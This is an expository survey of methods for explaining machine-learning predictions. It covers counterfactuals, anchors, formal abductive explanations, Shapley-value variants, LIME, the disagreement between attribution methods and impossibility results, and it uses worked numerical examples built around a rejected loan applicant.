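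Scientists still misinterpret the p-value, even though it has a valid interpretation that textbooks have explained for a century. Bordt and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for complicated statistics that have no interpretation at all. They cite papers documenting that people have wrongly assumed that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant, that a model is fair if race gets zero attribution, and that explanations reveal causes in the world. The comparison makes the premise plausible, but it doesn't show how much an interpretation would reduce such errors.

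### Showing that a formula captures a concept

Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an intuitive concept, because the concept is not a formula. Bordt and colleagues borrow two weaker kinds of argument from philosophy.

One argument for a formalization is convergence, where several people formalize a concept independently and their definitions turn out to be equivalent. The standard example is computability. In the 1930s, logicians proposed three definitions of what a person could compute by following fixed rules. Alan Turing used an idealized machine that reads and writes symbols, Alonzo Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus, and the third, general recursive functions, built complicated functions out of simple ones. All three define exactly the same set of functions, which is good evidence that they capture something real.

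The other is the argument by derivation, in which one lists the properties that any formalization should have and proves that only one candidate has them all. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox did this for degrees of belief. He required, among other things, that the degree of belief in a statement determine the degree of belief in its negation, and that different ways of reasoning to the same conclusion give the same degree of belief. Any measure that meets his requirements follows the rules of probability, apart from a change of scale.

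Benchmarks can't replace these arguments. Economists use both the mean and the median to describe incomes, and they know that a few billionaires raise the mean far more than the median. Nobody learned this by scoring the two on typical datasets. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that any single statistic will formalize a concept as broad as trust.

### Counterfactual explanations

Among explanation methods, Bordt and colleagues name counterfactual explanations and anchors as two that pass. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if they had had certain other values and everything else had stayed the same. To find one for an input x, a computer searches for the x′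 that minimizes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. As a first choice for d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median). This distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

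A counterfactual explanation shows what would need to change to get a different prediction. The rejected applicant earns 40,000 and has a debt ratio of 0.5. An income just over 75,000 would change the prediction, and so would a debt ratio a little under 0.27. We hold the two late payments fixed because they are in the past. Which counterfactual is closer depends on the distance d. In raw units, with income in thousands, the changes are 35 and 0.23, so the lower debt ratio is much closer. If we instead divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, and those deviations are 20 for income and 0.1 for the debt ratio, the distances become 1.75 and 2.33, and the higher income is the nearest counterfactual.

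Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, LSAT admission test score and race. They asked what would give a student an average predicted grade.

| Student's actual record | Nearest by unweighted squared distance | Nearest by the suggested distance |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average 3.1, LSAT 39.0 | Grade average 1.5, LSAT 38.4 | Grade average 3.1, LSAT 34.0 |
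| Grade average 2.7, LSAT 18.3 | Grade average 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | Grade average 2.7, LSAT 34.9 |

No student has a grade average of 8.4, but the formula finds a nearby input without testing whether such a person could exist. Computer scientists use nearly the same search to fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to see. Wachter and colleagues warn that the "possible" in "closest possible world" matters at least as much as the "closest".

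So counterfactual explanations diverge too, yet Bordt and colleagues fault only attribution methods for this. A good reason to treat the two differently is that both of the applicant's counterfactuals are true. Anyone can check either one by computing f once, and a bank could send both. The bank would need to state a distance measure only if it called one of them the "nearest".

A feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still have affected the decision. For the two black students in the example, the suggested distance gave counterfactuals that changed their race to white, which shows that the network's score depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, the nearest counterfactual for the lender's model may mention only income, even though a lower debt ratio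 would also have reversed the decision. A counterfactual also does not tell the applicant how to reach the new values, which is the problem of recourse.

### Anchors

An anchor has to fix a prediction only nearly always. In the definition by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, a rule A is an anchor for the input x if x satisfies A and

P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ τ

where z is a random input from a distribution D of altered versions of x, and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. The probability on the left is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the probability that a random z satisfies the rule at all, and among the anchors for an input, the one with the highest coverage is best.

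One candidate rule for explaining the applicant's rejection is "a debt ratio of 0.5 and two late payments". The lender's model rejects everyone who satisfies this rule and earns no more than 75,000. If 96% of the people in D who satisfy the rule earn no more than 75,000, the rule has a precision of 0.96 and is an anchor. In a richer district where only 80% do, the same rule is not an anchor, even though the applicant and model are the same. An anchor's meaning therefore depends on D, and someone who receives the rule without D doesn't know what "nearly always" refers to.

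Computing the precision exactly is usually infeasible, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling. It starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, keeps the ten most promising candidates, and uses its samples to distinguish between the best ones. The resulting rule meets the precision threshold with high probability.

Bordt and colleagues describe the concept behind anchors rather loosely as "Similar observations should have the same label". A better description is the question "Which feature values are enough to make this prediction very likely?" An anchor gives no information about what the model does when the rule does not apply, so a person with a debt ratio of 0.6 may also be rejected.

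Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people notice such limits. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output on new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. One model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. After seeing one LIME explanation of this model, students made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. After seeing one anchor, they made a prediction in only 43% of cases but were always right. The test measures interpretability as Been Kim defines it, and the result is some direct evidence that a clearly limited explanation prevents overconfidence. But after a second explanation the LIME group was right slightly more often (90% against 87%), and for a model that predicted reoffending, the two groups were about equally accurate after one explanation.

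Anchors work badly near a decision boundary, where almost any change reverses the prediction. The census model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for his prediction had nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. The anchor was correct, but it applied to very few other people.

### Explanations with a logical guarantee

An anchor allows exceptions, so two people can get the same explanation for opposite decisions. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) illustrates this with a story about two friends who apply for a loan at the same bank. The bank rejects Clive and explains that he is between 30 and 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000. It approves Bessie and gives her the same explanation. The paper reports that earlier work found similar conflicts for up to 99.7% of cases with some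 datasets and models.

Their alternative is to require a guarantee. Let v be the input and c the model's prediction for it. An *abductive explanation* is a set X of features such that

for every possible input x: if x agrees with v on all features in X, then the model predicts c

and such that no feature can be left out of X without losing the guarantee. It answers the question "Why this prediction?" A *contrastive explanation* answers "Why not another one?" It is a minimal set Y of features such that changing only those features, in some way, can change the prediction.

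Their example is a tiny neural network that outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, and 0 if both are 0. For the input (1, 0) the output is 1. To find an abductive explanation, the algorithm starts with both features and tries to drop each in turn. Without x1, the input could be (0, 0), which gives 0, so x1 has to stay. Without x2, the input could be (1, 1), which still gives 1, so x2 can go, leaving x1 = 1 as the explanation.

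The result is less helpful for the rejected applicant. A high enough income would reverse the decision, whatever the bank's usual customers earn, so the explanation has to include income. Either a debt ratio of zero or a record with no late payments would also reverse it. The only abductive explanation therefore consists of all three features, which just repeats the application. Each feature on its own is a contrastive explanation. An abductive explanation is always a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

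This link lets a program list all the explanations for a decision and so check whether any of them includes gender, which one counterfactual is not enough to settle. If some do, the applicant has grounds for asking why. If none do, changing gender alone would not reverse this decision, and gender belongs to no minimal set of features whose change can reverse it. Gender could still matter for an applicant with different values for the other features.

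The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of features, but each check must determine whether any input with the fixed values gets a different prediction, and how hard that is depends on the model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report fast (polynomial-time) algorithms for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which combine evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. For random forests the problem is hard in theory, but in practice programs found a guaranteed explanation faster than the Anchors algorithm found one without a guarantee. For neural networks they knew of no efficient method in 2022. Finding the smallest explanation, rather than one from which no feature can be dropped, is hard even for decision trees.

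Even models that are interpretable by design can benefit from a precise explanation method. People usually explain a decision tree's prediction by reading off the conditions along the path, but in experiments with standard tree-building programs, often more than 80% of the paths contained conditions that the prediction did not need.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that the guarantee of a formal explanation covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, and that these explanations can be too long for people to use. Their conclusion that formal explanations are the only viable kind in high-risk settings therefore goes too far. The applicant might learn more from the anchor, provided the bank also reported its precision and the population it came from.

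### Additive models

The same test works for models that people read directly. A generalized additive model predicts with a sum of curves, one for each feature:

z = β₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

The lender's model is a simple case in which every curve is a straight line. Bordt and colleagues use this class to argue that people should ask which questions they can answer with a model instead of whether it is interpretable. Someone who looks at the curves can tell whether a hospital's model rates patients with pneumonia as high-risk, or how a prediction would change if a feature changed.

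The curves don't show, for example, whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once it is in use. Suppose that everyone in one group earns 76,000, everyone in another earns 40,000, and all of them have the rejected applicant's debt ratio and late payments. The lender would approve the entire first group and reject the entire second. The curves can't reveal this disparity because it depends on who applies, but a fairness measure, such as the difference in approval rates, captures it directly. Bordt and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that auditors should use such a statistic where one exists rather than try to infer fairness from a general-purpose explanation.

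### Other accounts of what an explanation is

For Bordt and colleagues, the interpretation is part of the method. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues give a rival account in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, in which people supply the interpretation. They define evidence as any objective information taken from a model, such as its parameters or gradients. An interpretation is a hypothesis about what the evidence means, and an explanation is the result of applying that hypothesis to the evidence. The explanation is faithful to the extent that the hypothesis correctly describes what the model does, and plausible to the extent that it fits the user's understanding of the model.

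Attention weights show why it helps to separate evidence from interpretation. Many language models compute, for each token, how much weight to give to the other tokens, and researchers commonly assumed that a large weight meant an important token. The weights are real quantities in the model, so the evidence was fine, but Rizzo and colleagues point to several studies that refuted this interpretation. Their account better describes how research proceeds, since a hypothesis can hold for one model and fail for another. It is less useful to someone choosing a method, because it allows any interpretation until somebody tests it.

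Another view, from *Statistics and explainability* (Ghidini, 2024), is that a computed explanation is an estimate of an expected value, such as the average change in a model's output or error when someone perturbs a feature. Once researchers have defined that value, they can ask how far an estimate is from it, prove that the estimate improves with more data, and report a confidence interval. In the four-row example, one shuffle of x1 gave an importance of 4 and another gave 20, but both were estimates of the same quantity, whose value was 10.

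A confidence interval around 10 shows how precisely we know the number, but not what the number is useful for. Ghidini concedes that statistics cannot determine the purpose of an explanation. The estimation view therefore complements the demand for an interpretation but does not replace it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the estimation view to causal questions. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs of people. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values could still predict, to some extent, whether film reviews were positive. It would be correct to report that those values carry information about sentiment, but not that the model had learned to recognize it.

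In this framework, researchers specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error. If several are equally good, the task is not *identifiable*, and researchers should report all of them. The criterion of Bordt and colleagues does not cover this case, because a clear question can still have more than one answer. In the small network above, the input (1, 1) has two abductive explanations, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. Both are correct, and a program that prints only one gives the impression that the other feature did not matter.

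*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also replies directly to Bordt and colleagues that descriptive statistics are enough for claims about what a model does on ordinary inputs. But a claim that one component carries out a certain step is about what would happen if someone changed that component, so it needs a causal test, as in research on the inner workings of neural networks.

Bordt and colleagues expect most explanations of models to be tools for experts, like the p-value. They consider the most important rival view to be that these explanations should resemble the ones people give for their own behaviour. On that view, we should be able to understand a model as we understand a colleague, by asking for its reasons, and so come to trust it and work with it. Bordt and colleagues regard the similarity as superficial. Their expectation seems right for SHAP, which takes some training to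 use correctly. It is less convincing for the applicant, who is owed an answer that can be understood without training in statistics, and they themselves say that people need no specialized knowledge to interpret a counterfactual explanation.

### The objection that "clear" is undefined

One objection to a definition that requires a clear relationship is that "clear" is itself informal. If two researchers disagree about whether SHAP has an interpretation, the definition includes no calculation that would settle it.

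Bordt and colleagues accept the starting point of this objection, though they do not discuss the objection in this form. They say there is no strict way to prove that a statistic formalizes an intuitive concept, because the concept is informal, and that the arguments from convergence and derivation only "come close to proving such statements". The same is true of computability, and few computer scientists worry about it.

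The reply works for computability because the definitions converged. SHAP is a harder case because the argument for it is a derivation. Rizzo and colleagues recount that Lundberg and Lee listed three properties and showed that only their method has all of them. The contributions must add up to the prediction being explained, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes to rely more on that feature. This looks like a success by the standard of Cox's theorem, yet Bordt and colleagues count SHAP among the methods without an interpretation.

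Both positions are defensible, because a derivation is only as good as the properties it assumes. Cox's requirements are close to what people mean by reasonable belief. But few people who ask which feature was important have SHAP's three properties in mind, and someone who wants to know what would happen without a feature may reject a rule that divides credit among all of them. The properties provably lead to SHAP, but whether they describe importance depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

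## Feature importance as a name for several quantities

SHAP takes its formula from Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how the members of a group should divide what they earn together. He proved that only one rule meets his conditions. Someone still has to decide what counts as the payout before applying that rule to a model, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP is the correct measure of importance, though many people take it as proof.

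### Shapley's rule

Suppose consultant A could earn 10 alone and consultant B could earn 20, but together they earn 50. Write v(S) for what a group S earns. Shapley's rule pays player i

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where n is the number of players, |S| is the size of the group, and the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The formula describes players who join one at a time in a random order. Each gets the amount by which joining raises the earnings, averaged over all orders. If A joins first, A adds 10 and B adds 40. If B joins first, B adds 20 and A adds 30. So A gets 20 and B gets 30.

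Mathematicians usually state Shapley's conditions as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
- Null player: someone who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games and add up the earnings, their payments add up too.

Only one rule satisfies all the axioms. If a game pays 1 when everyone in a certain team is present and 0 otherwise, the axioms require that players outside the team get nothing and the members share the 1 equally. Any other game is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines its payments too. The consultants' game pays 10 if A is present, 20 if B is present, and another 20 if both are. A gets 10 plus half of the last 20, which is again 20. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the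 axioms determine the payments even if they apply only to one game and the games that can be built from its parts.

The derivation of Shapley values justifies a way to share credit, but it is less clear whether it also justifies a measure of importance. Suppose the model is f(x) = x1·x2, the input is (1, 1), and a missing feature counts as 0. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/2, because the two are symmetric and their values must add up to 1. But removing either feature lowers the output by 1. The Shapley value is therefore the right answer for someone who wants x1's fair share of the output, but not for someone who wants to know what would happen without x1.

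*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes this complaint more generally. It argues that the game underlying Shapley values does not match the uses people propose for the results, and it advises against using the values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

### What a model predicts without a feature

A model with three inputs can't run on two, so to treat features as players in a game, we have to define v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that the attribution is unique only for a given way of handling missing features, and the axioms don't determine which way to use.

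Two definitions are most common. The *marginal* version keeps the known features fixed, draws values for the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the model's output. The *conditional* version averages only over cases that have the known values.

Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose the model is f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores x2. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, their correlation is 0.8, and we want to explain the prediction at (1, 1).

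| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x2 alone is known. For two standard normal features with correlation 0.8, the expected value of x1 given x2 = 1 is 0.8. With two features, the Shapley value of x2 is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

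Marginal: φ₂ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0

Conditional: φ₂ = ½ · (0.8 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.4

Each set of values must add up to 1, so x1 gets 1 in the marginal version and 0.6 in the conditional one. The remaining 0.4 goes to a feature the model never uses.

| Quantity | x1 | x2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | How fast does the output change if someone changes this input slightly? |
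| Marginal Shapley value | 1 | 0 | How far does the output move, on average over all orders, when someone sets this input to its actual value? |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.4 | How far does a forecast of the output move, on average over all orders, when someone learns this feature's value? |

The gradient and the marginal values agree only because x1 lies one unit above its mean. At the point (2, 2), the gradient is still (1, 0), but the marginal values are (2, 0) and the conditional values are (1.2, 0.8).

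As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, the null player axiom allows x2 to receive credit in the conditional game. The axiom applies to v, not f, and x2 is not a null player in that game because knowing it raises the forecast from 0 to 0.8. They still conclude that the marginal version is the right one, because a program's inputs cause its output. Setting one input and leaving the others alone is therefore an intervention on the program, and averaging over the untouched inputs gives the intervention's expected effect. This requires no knowledge of how the features are related in the world.

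In the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations. They then assumed independent features to make the calculation easier, which turns the conditional expectations into marginal ones. Other researchers tried to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional expectations more closely. Janzing and colleagues reject the original definition, arguing that the marginal expectations were correct all along and that these changes made SHAP worse.

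Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that with so many versions in use, the uniqueness result has become meaningless. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values also gave some credit to the other seven. They also found that if each of a patient's feature values is unique in the data, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same amount. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave body mass index and sex identical attributions.

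They prefer to replace missing features with values from a single baseline input, a version that has its own uniqueness theorem. As with Integrated Gradients, the attributions depend on which baseline someone chooses. For example, if the baseline is another applicant with the same debt ratio, the rejected applicant's debt ratio receives an attribution of zero.

The conditional version has uses. Suppose a lender's model uses only x1, the applicant's income, and x2 is the average income in the applicant's district. An auditor who wants to know whether the model's decisions differ by district can tell from the positive value for x2 that they do. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. This seems correct, though the auditor would learn more from the 0.8 than from the 0.4, since it's hard to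 think of a question an auditor would ask that 0.4 answers. Someone who knows only x2 should expect an output of 0.8, while someone who already knows x1 learns nothing from x2, and the Shapley value of 0.4 is the average of 0.8 and 0.

The marginal version also has a drawback. Like a partial dependence plot, it runs the model on combinations of features that hardly ever occur together, and the model may behave strangely there. An explanation that is true to the model can still credit a feature that has nothing to do with the target, since *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both versions of SHAP among the methods that credit suppressor variables.

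Many authors call the marginal version "interventional", which can be confusing because the intervention is on the program's inputs, not on the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines a version that uses causal relations in the world. In our example, if x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises the expected x1 to 0.8, and the causal values are (0.6, 0.4). If x1 causes x2, setting x2 doesn't affect x1, and the values are (1, 0). The model and the data are the same in both cases, so an analyst needs a causal graph to choose between them, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out.

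### LIME's neighbourhood

LIME avoids the question of credit by describing the model near one input. It chooses the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z of the input, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, for example for using many features. If g is linear, this is an ordinary weighted regression, and its coefficients are the explanation. A common choice of weight is π(z) = exp(−d² / σ²), where d is the distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.

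The method does not determine σ. Suppose a single-feature model is f(x) = x³ − 3x, and we want to explain its output at x = 0. The curve falls between −1 and 1 and rises everywhere else. If the weighted copies follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation s, the best-fitting straight line has slope 3s² − 3.

| Spread of the copies (s) | Slope of the LIME line |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.97 |
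| 0.5 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 |

So the same method, applied to the same model and input, can show that the feature lowers the output, has no effect or raises it. Each slope is correct for changes of a certain size. Someone who plans to change the feature by 0.1 can use the first row, but LIME's users rarely start from a planned change. By default, the standard software sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, regardless of what the user wants to know.

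For text and images, LIME usually switches parts of the input on and off, so it also needs a definition of "missing". It deletes words from a text and replaces a patch of an image with the average of the neighbouring patches.

Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's settings as heuristic and prove that one set of weights makes the regression return Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, uses these weights. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two gets 1/8. Copies that keep all or none get infinite weight, which forces the regression to fit them exactly. LIME would give a copy that keeps three features more weight than a copy that keeps one, because the copy with three is closer to the original. Kernel SHAP removes LIME's arbitrary neighbourhood width, but it does so by no longer weighting copies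 by their closeness to the original.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people use several of these methods at once. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods couldn't be compared. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

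The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Suppose one method explains the lender's decision with income (+), late payments (−) and debt ratio (−), in that order, and another with income (+), debt ratio (−) and late payments (+).

| Measure | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
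| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. The data included 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, with seven features), 1,000 German loan applicants (with twenty features), news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more for the loan applicants and more still for text, where most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank.

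On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of the image. Two of the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 people, about half of them from universities, compared pairs of explanations for the same defendant and judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When asked which they would rely on, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements it was part of, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. Their reasons were often unrelated to the explanations themselves. In a third of the answers, they cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data. In another 32%, they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, which defeats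 the purpose if the aim is to find out whether the model is behaving unexpectedly.

The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either resolve disagreements with arbitrary heuristics or don't know how to resolve them. It comes from the 14 people in this second study who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two used a measure of how well the explanation fits the model. Fourteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but none described a procedure that started from the question they needed to answer.

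Much of the disagreement follows from the definitions. Across the models on which they could compute gradients, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, while the gradient and gradient times input consistently disagreed. A linear model f(x) = x1 + 2·x2 at the point (3, 1) shows why. The gradient is (1, 2), and so is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input is (3, 2), and so is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The gradient ranks x2 first because the output is more sensitive to it, and gradient times input ranks x1 first because x1 accounts for more of the output, so the two rankings don't conflict.

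*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a way to check whether two methods really disagree. The analyst first confirms that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then compares how they treat missing features and which baselines they use, and then measures the sampling error. Only the differences that remain count as real disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for regions of the data where different explanations agree, because dependence between features can make marginal and conditional explanations differ even in a model without interactions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that the methods agree about it. The explanations then agree because the model has changed, and users still don't know which question the shared ranking answers.

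Other researchers hold the method fixed and vary the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model that make the same predictions, and the attributions differ. Even retraining the same type of model can change the attributions. *Signal or noise?* examines neural networks that classify heart recordings. Networks that differed only in their random starting point all performed well, but their attributions had an average correlation of 0.52.

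Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this is unavoidable. When two features are so strongly correlated that a model can use either, one training run may produce a model that relies on x1 and another a model that relies on x2, with nearly the same predictions. A ranking that stays the same between these runs must be wrong about one of the models, unless it ranks the two features as tied. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Their example is a credit model in which SHAP ranks income as the main reason about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half, depending on the random seed.

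The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 models and to report ties. This makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what the data support. But the lender used only one model to reject the applicant, and an average that includes other models does not explain that decision.

### Counterexamples to SHAP

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with the abductive explanations of the previous section, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant if it belongs to none. They then show that there are models and inputs for which

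1. an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value,
2. an irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one,
3. a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero, or
4. a relevant feature gets zero while an irrelevant one does not.

These are exact Shapley values, so more computing power would not help.

The tiny network from the previous section, which outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, already has the first problem. For the input (1, 0), x1 = 1 guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Knowing only that x2 = 0 lowers it to 1/2, and once x1 = 1 is known, x2 makes no difference. So

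φ₂ = ½ · (1/2 − 3/4) + ½ · (1 − 1) = −1/8

The third problem needs three features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1, or if x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. For the input (1, 1, 1) it outputs 1. The minimal sets that guarantee this output are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, so x2 is relevant. If all eight inputs are equally likely, adding x2 first or last doesn't change the expected output. If only x1 is known, adding x2 raises the expected output by 1/4, because it guarantees a 1. If only x3 is known, adding x2 lowers the expected output by 1/4, because x2 = 1 rules out one of the ways to get a 1. These effects cancel, so the Shapley value of x2 is 0.

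*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* concludes that Shapley values will mislead decision makers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports a separate, more practical problem. In the group's experiments, the numbers from the SHAP software had little or no correlation with exact Shapley values.

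A defender of SHAP can reply that the −1/8 is not an error, because someone who learns that x2 = 0 should lower their expectation of a 1. The counterexamples show that Shapley values do not measure logical relevance, but Shapley's axioms do not require them to. The counterexamples still refute a common reading of SHAP plots, that a bar of length zero means the feature did not matter to the prediction.

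*Explainability is NOT a Game* mentions a proposed alternative score that respects relevance, but leaves open how it relates to Shapley values. One repair keeps Shapley's formula but changes the game, so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Irrelevant features are then null players, so they get zero, and every relevant feature gets a positive value. The tiny network's features get 1 and 0, and the three features in the other example get 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Political scientists use the same calculation to measure the power of voters in a committee. This repair requires determining whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, which is hard for large neural networks. The values also no longer measure how much a feature moved a score.

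### The impossibility theorem

Many people use attributions to predict how a model's output would change. For example, they infer from a feature's positive attribution that increasing the feature would raise the score. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that, under three assumptions, this inference can be no better than a random guess.

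*Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ(f, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X follows a baseline distribution, which may be the data or a single point. *Linearity* here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, these two assumptions determine the attributions of every such sum:

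φⱼ(f, x) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP satisfy both assumptions. Conditional SHAP does not, since it gave x2 a value of 0.4 in a model that ignores x2. The third assumption is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave one way near x and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this assumption.

Now suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when feature j increases a little from its present value. Let F₁ be the models for which it rises throughout a small neighbourhood of x, and F₀ those for which it falls. The user sees only the attributions and answers "rises" with probability h(φ(f, x)), where h can be any rule at all. Two numbers describe how good the rule is in the worst case:

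sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ(f, x)) for any f in F₁

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ(f, x)) for any f in F₀

The theorem states that for every rule h

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. So in the worst case, no rule based on the attributions does better than guessing.

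The proof relies on attributions depending on the model's behaviour far from x, which the user isn't asking about. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and an applicant has the value 5. Two models both output −2.5 for values below 4 or above 6. Between 4 and 6, model A outputs x − 5 and model B outputs 5 − x. At 5, both output 0. Both also average −2 over the data, because 80% of the values lie in the outer region and the middle part averages to zero. Marginal SHAP therefore gives the feature a value of 0 − (−2) = 2 in both models. But if the applicant's value rises to 5.5, model A's output rises by 0.5 and model B's falls by 0.5. Any rule that uses only the SHAP value must give the same answer for both models.

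To prove the general result, we start with any behaviour near x and adjust the model elsewhere until the average, and therefore the attribution, has whatever value we choose. With several features, we do this separately for each feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two practical tasks: finding out whether a model depends on a spurious feature, and advising a person which way to change a feature to get a better decision. In their experiments with trained neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing on these tasks. The experiments matter because the theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might have worked better on models people actually train.

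### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. To tell model A from model B, a user only has to compute the output at 5.5. For a larger neighbourhood or several features, the user samples more points and reports how often the output rises. They found that this simple approach can beat many of the more complex attribution methods. It also lets the user see how much computation an answer takes, since a vague question or a large neighbourhood requires more evaluations.

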